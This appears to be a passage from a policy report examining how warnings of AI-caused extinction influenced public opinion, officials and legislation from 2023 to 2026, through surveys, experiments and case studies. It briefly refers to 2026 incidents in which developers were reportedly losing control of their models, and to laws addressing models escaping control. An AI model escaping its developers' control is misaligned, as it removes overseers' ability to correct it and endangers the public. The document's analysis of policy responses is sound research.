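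Pollsters cannot plan a survey around a surprise resignation, but many surveys are under way in any given week. If one had been running from 5 to 12 September, its analysts could have compared people who answered before Coxon's post with people who answered after it. Apart from the post, both groups would have been exposed to nearly the same news. The analysts would still need to check that the early and late respondents were similar, since people who reply on the first day tend to differ from those who need reminders.

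Survey questions about other subjects would help rule out a general change of mood. If concern about extinction from AI rose by 8 points while concern about nuclear war and about AI in daily life stayed the same, a warning about AI and extinction would be a plausible cause. If all three rose together, the cause was probably broader.

None of this evidence separates the effect of a warning from that of an incident in the same month. Researchers would need a randomised experiment to do that. Suppose they question 4,000 people and find that 58% are concerned. They then pay a random half to read the warnings in full. Two weeks later, 67% of the readers and 62% of the others are concerned. Reading the warnings raised concern by 5 points, and everything else in those two weeks raised it by 4. The 5 points probably understate the total effect, because some people in the other half will have seen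 the warnings anyway. The researchers should then ask both halves the same questions again some months later. Neither the Harvard study nor the Observatory's included such a follow-up.

Two existing surveys provide a baseline for the simpler kind of test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked an online panel of American adults, recruited by random sampling, the same core questions about AI in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July, with about 1,300 people each time. The second survey ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and most people had probably answered before they heard about the attack on Hugging Face. A third survey with the same wording would show how much opinion changed over the summer and autumn of 2026, though it could not separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings.

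## Effects of warnings on policymakers

On 13 September 2023, in her annual State of the Union speech, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the European Parliament the CAIS statement, which warned that AI could cause human extinction. Later in the speech, she announced that the European Union would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups so they could train their models.

A warning can lead policymakers to do at least four things: repeat it, put the danger on the agenda by holding a hearing or a summit, change their view of the danger, or change the law. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an official may quote a warning without believing it, or believe it but say nothing in public for fear of ridicule. Repetition is the easiest effect to observe, but it takes an official almost no effort.

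### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Researchers have rarely asked officials the same questions before and after a wave of warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and another 504 in May and June 2023. Between the surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. The CAIS statement appeared around the time of the second survey.

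| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support for regulation is probably real. The 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, who favour regulation less, and that would have lowered the figure. Different officials answered each year, so the survey can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

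Support for particular policies, such as stronger antitrust rules or a tax on robots, did not change significantly. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy each year, so the survey could easily have missed changes of less than 10 points. Still, support for regulation in general rose by 18 points. Officials may have decided that the government should do something about AI without deciding which policies they favored.

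It's less clear whether they came to expect more harm. They became much gloomier about AI's overall effect, but their answers about specific effects, such as surveillance or jobs, did not shift significantly when Hatz and colleagues counted "I don't know" as neutral. When the researchers instead estimated what people who said "I don't know" would have answered, expected benefits fell by about 0.28 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and expected harms to the country as a whole rose by 0.29.

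The survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which many analysts credit with the surge in AI regulation. It also had no question about extinction. The closest one was about war between great powers, which 56% of officials expected AI to make more likely. If the researchers know when each official replied, they could compare replies from before and after 30 May 2023, which would be an easy but partial test of the CAIS statement's effect.

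These officials also have little power over AI, so they were mostly supporting action that other people would have to take. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face any such decisions in the next few years.

### Getting a legislator's attention

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though the best one on AI tested attention rather than belief. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI and a webinar on the subject. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random, half emphasising technological competition and half ethics. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with fact sheets, and a control group got only the think tank's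 background. One story was about the race with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers counted clicks on links, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had responded, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party.

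None of these emails was about extinction, and a legislator's assistant who clicks on a link may not have been persuaded of anything. Attempts to make a message more striking can also fail. *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change*, by Loria, Pugel and colleagues, reports four trials in which a plain control message drew more clicks on a fact sheet than messages using common advocacy tactics. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a more dramatic email about AI would reach more legislators.

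Researchers can also test whether information changes a legislator's position. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four at random, so he could compare their positions on those bills with their positions on the rest. The interviewer introduced the research as an optimistic account of lawmakers. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on warnings of AI catastrophe.

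### The response in 2023

The warnings of 2023 reached heads of government quickly. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The CAIS statement appeared on 30 May, and on 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Price notes that existential risk was discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit took place at Bletchley Park that November.

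A week before the summit, Sunak quoted the CAIS statement in a speech, but he also told people not to lose sleep over the danger and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not mention extinction or nuclear war. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, governments were a station that weakened the signal, perhaps because 28 of them had to agree on the wording.

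The warnings very probably helped to put the danger on the agenda, since Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted one. The CAIS statement's own contribution is harder to judge. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with three of its most prominent signatories, so their private arguments might have led to the summit even if they had never signed anything. The US Congress had also shown interest before the statement, when it asked in 2022 for the assessment that RAND later produced.

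There is less evidence that the warnings affected the law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so the warnings of 2023 didn't prompt it, though negotiators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models in late 2023. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had also been alarmed by a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

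American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, according to figures cited by Hatz and colleagues. Fourteen became law. They dealt with matters such as police use of AI, profiling and faked political adverts, not extinction. The launch of ChatGPT explains this pattern better than the warnings do. Warnings of catastrophe may also have drawn legislators' attention to AI and led them to deal with the problems they understood, rather than distracting them from those problems.

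Legislators can also change a warning as they repeat it. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened human survival, then told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024 and notes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The senators therefore heard about AI's promise and its dangers largely from the people building it.

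In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. It considered an existential catastrophe almost certain not to happen within three years and very unlikely within ten. It also said such concerns must not distract ministers from more immediate problems, which is the distraction hypothesis applied to a government. Yet officials' opinions of the extinction warning are evidently a poor guide to how much regulation they want. The committee favoured mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, while Sunak had quoted the warning but declined to rush into regulation.

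### A campaign among British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has presented the extinction warning to British politicians individually. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the group had no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, it had collected 125 signatures for a statement on AI, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI produced the analysis, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

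Signing the statement commits a politician to less than recognising extinction risk, which is how the analysis describes it. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called this risk a global priority, and that report is accurate however dangerous AI is. It leaves out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. But the signatories go further than quoting someone else's warning when they state directly that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation.

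About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The briefings may well have persuaded some of them, but politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably easier to persuade than those who refuse. ControlAI could measure its effect by choosing at random whom to invite first. If it invited 300 of 600 uncommitted politicians, and six months later 40 of them had signed, compared with 10 of the other 300, the invitations would have produced about 30 signatures.

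Signatures have led to some parliamentary activity. The House of Lords has since held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment would also require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, so the campaign's influence on the text is unusually clear. But the Commons had not considered it by May, and backbench amendments rarely become law without government support.

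lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven, as lgonza acknowledges, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. Companies can also ask ministers for stricter rules, so the count doesn't measure opposition to regulation. Still, ministers control most legislation, so persuading backbenchers is a slow way to change the law.

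The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also heard different sides of the argument. At one session it took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor best known for his work on how people use AI.

### What members of Congress say

Few members of Congress had said much about very capable AI when *What Washington Says About AGI* collected their public statements. It used one language model to search for the statements and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. The published quotes were checked, but it describes its scores as noisy, so the individual statements are better evidence than the totals.

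Two of those statements rely directly on expert warnings. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat, and that "We might want to listen." Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, named Hinton and argued that even a one in 1,000 chance of humanity ending is too high to ignore. His argument is close to Price's "big bang, low bar" rule. But Beyer was also studying for a master's degree in machine learning, so Hinton may have confirmed a worry he would have had anyway.

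Party is now a better guide to a member's general attitude to AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members in 2026 by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Many Republicans said that the United States had to keep pace with China. The journalist admitted that her method was subjective. It also partly recorded how members wanted to appear, because she emailed them to check her classifications. Democratic press staff protested that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats moved to "mixed".

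The partisan divide is recent. According to NOTUS, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations in 2024, but members said cooperation had since stalled. One Democrat blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made by AI. Unlike extinction, that harm already had identifiable victims.

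State legislatures had gone through a similar change. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they contacted, and studied laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Early on, AI wasn't associated with either party, so a bill's supporters could present it as part of whichever policy area they expected to cause less conflict, such as insurance rather than criminal justice. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over, lobbyists organised, and proposals became stricter. Even a warning of extinction can lead to an old dispute, because the usual remedy is government regulation, which Republicans and Democrats have argued about for decades.

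Surveys of congressional aides have asked about matters other than catastrophic AI risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides preferred a mix of federal and state rules on AI to a single set of federal rules. Aides could hold that view whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### The response in 2026

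In September 2026, about two months before the midterm elections, lawmakers from both parties were proposing AI legislation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the proposals to concern, after the summer's incidents, that developers were losing control of their models. It also refers to people who spoke to the news site Semafor on 10 September about negotiations. That was two days after Coxon resigned and two days before Amodei published his essay, so the negotiations had probably begun before either warning, though the warnings may have made them more urgent.

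Trump rejected calls for guardrails that month, then backed a voluntary White House accord with AI companies. The accord could be a concession to the warnings, the incidents or worried voters, all of which came before it. It could also be a way to avoid regulation, because a voluntary accord lets a president respond to public alarm while still opposing binding rules. Trump had called the warnings a hoax, so the accord is poor evidence that they changed his mind. NOTUS reports that he also issued an executive order in 2026 adding some oversight of AI companies, while generally opposing strict regulation.

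Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence. His demand resembles the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, so the September warnings were not the source of the idea. He has said that the science fiction fear of AI running the world is "not quite so outrageous" as people once thought. But concern about extinction may be only one of his reasons, since he has also sponsored a bill to halt data centre construction and usually asks who controls AI.

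States had also acted before September 2026. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including risks from models that escape their developers' control. The law addresses some of what technologists had warned about for years, though its threshold is far below extinction. States could pass such laws partly because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to block most of them for ten years.

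The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on AI in September. At the Security Council that month, Altman and Amodei had urged rival countries to cooperate, but China had signed the Bletchley Declaration almost three years earlier. Governments may want such talks because they fear AI, fear each other, or want to prevent an AI system from starting a war by mistake. The agreement alone does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

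### Why quoting a warning does not prove influence

The table separates what officials did from the reasons they gave or reporters attributed to them.

| Case | What officials did | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Repeated the warning | The CAIS statement |
| Sunak, 2023 | Repeated the warning and held a summit | The CAIS statement, among other risks |
| British parliamentarians, to May 2026 | Signed a statement, held debates and proposed an amendment | Warnings from scientists and company heads |
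| Many congressional Republicans, 2026 | Supported AI development and light regulation | Innovation and competition with China |
| Members of both parties in Congress, September 2026 | Proposed legislation | Loss of control in the summer's incidents |

Officials often quote experts to support a policy they already want. Von der Leyen was promoting an AI law, and the CAIS statement gave her an argument for it. If she had never read the statement, she might have given much the same speech with a different quotation, so her quoting it does not show that the warning changed what she did.

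Officials' public silence doesn't prove that warnings had no effect on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of current and former American national security officials and other specialists. It found a strong consensus for mandatory regulation of AI, though respondents had made few public calls for it. An official persuaded by a warning might instead credit a recent incident, which is easier to defend to voters than a forecast.

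The timing of a decision can rule out some explanations, as it does for the AI Act. Its content can also help identify what influenced it. If a law copies an unusual proposal from a warning, the warning probably influenced it, but a general promise of "safety" could have many other sources. The most convincing evidence would be officials reversing a public position soon after a briefing, with no incident or election in between.

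### Restraint or a race

Officials can accept that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still disagree about what to do. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country, but they also give power to the country that has them. Officials who think mainly about the destruction will look for treaties and inspections, while those who think mainly about the power will want to develop advanced AI before China does.

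*What Washington Says About AGI* collects statements that show both lines of thought, sometimes in the same person. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said AI raises "some of the same fundamental questions that nukes did", including who should use it and under what rules, but the writer classed her as mostly worried about losing to China. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off without AI, but that the race had begun and someone would win it. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

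Of the 21 members listed there as taking artificial general intelligence seriously, the writer described seven as worried only or mainly about the race with China. Six of the seven were Republicans. A warning that AI will be extraordinarily powerful may give these members a reason to build it faster.

An invented example shows how this can be consistent. Suppose an official rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100 and the harm from falling behind China at 20. She thinks that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, that slowing down with China would cut this to 2%, and that slowing down alone would cut it only to 8%. Racing then has an expected harm of 10. Slowing down has an expected harm of 2 if China does the same and 28 if it doesn't. She should slow down only if she thinks China is at least 69% likely to follow.

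Now suppose a warning persuades her that all three chances of catastrophe are twice as high as she had thought. She should then slow down if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that China will follow. The warning has moved her towards restraint, but if she puts that chance at 30%, she will still race. To change her decision, somebody would have to persuade her that China can be trusted or that inspectors could detect cheating. Technologists' warnings about the danger can't do that by themselves, which is one reason Amodei's proposals and the US–China dialogue matter.

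Some people who work on national security already doubt that leading the race is worth the danger. The survey by the Institute for Security and Technology defined an AI catastrophe as the death of at least 10 million people. About 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050, and 61% thought the chance was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. So at least a fifth must have thought the chance was below 5% but still at or above their limit.

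The survey had only 111 respondents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported it. The respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest AI threat to the United States, and a government can respond to that threat by racing to develop AI faster. They answered before the summer's incidents of lost control. Repeating the survey would show whether those incidents and the September warnings have lowered the risk they are willing to accept, or have only made them more determined to stay ahead.
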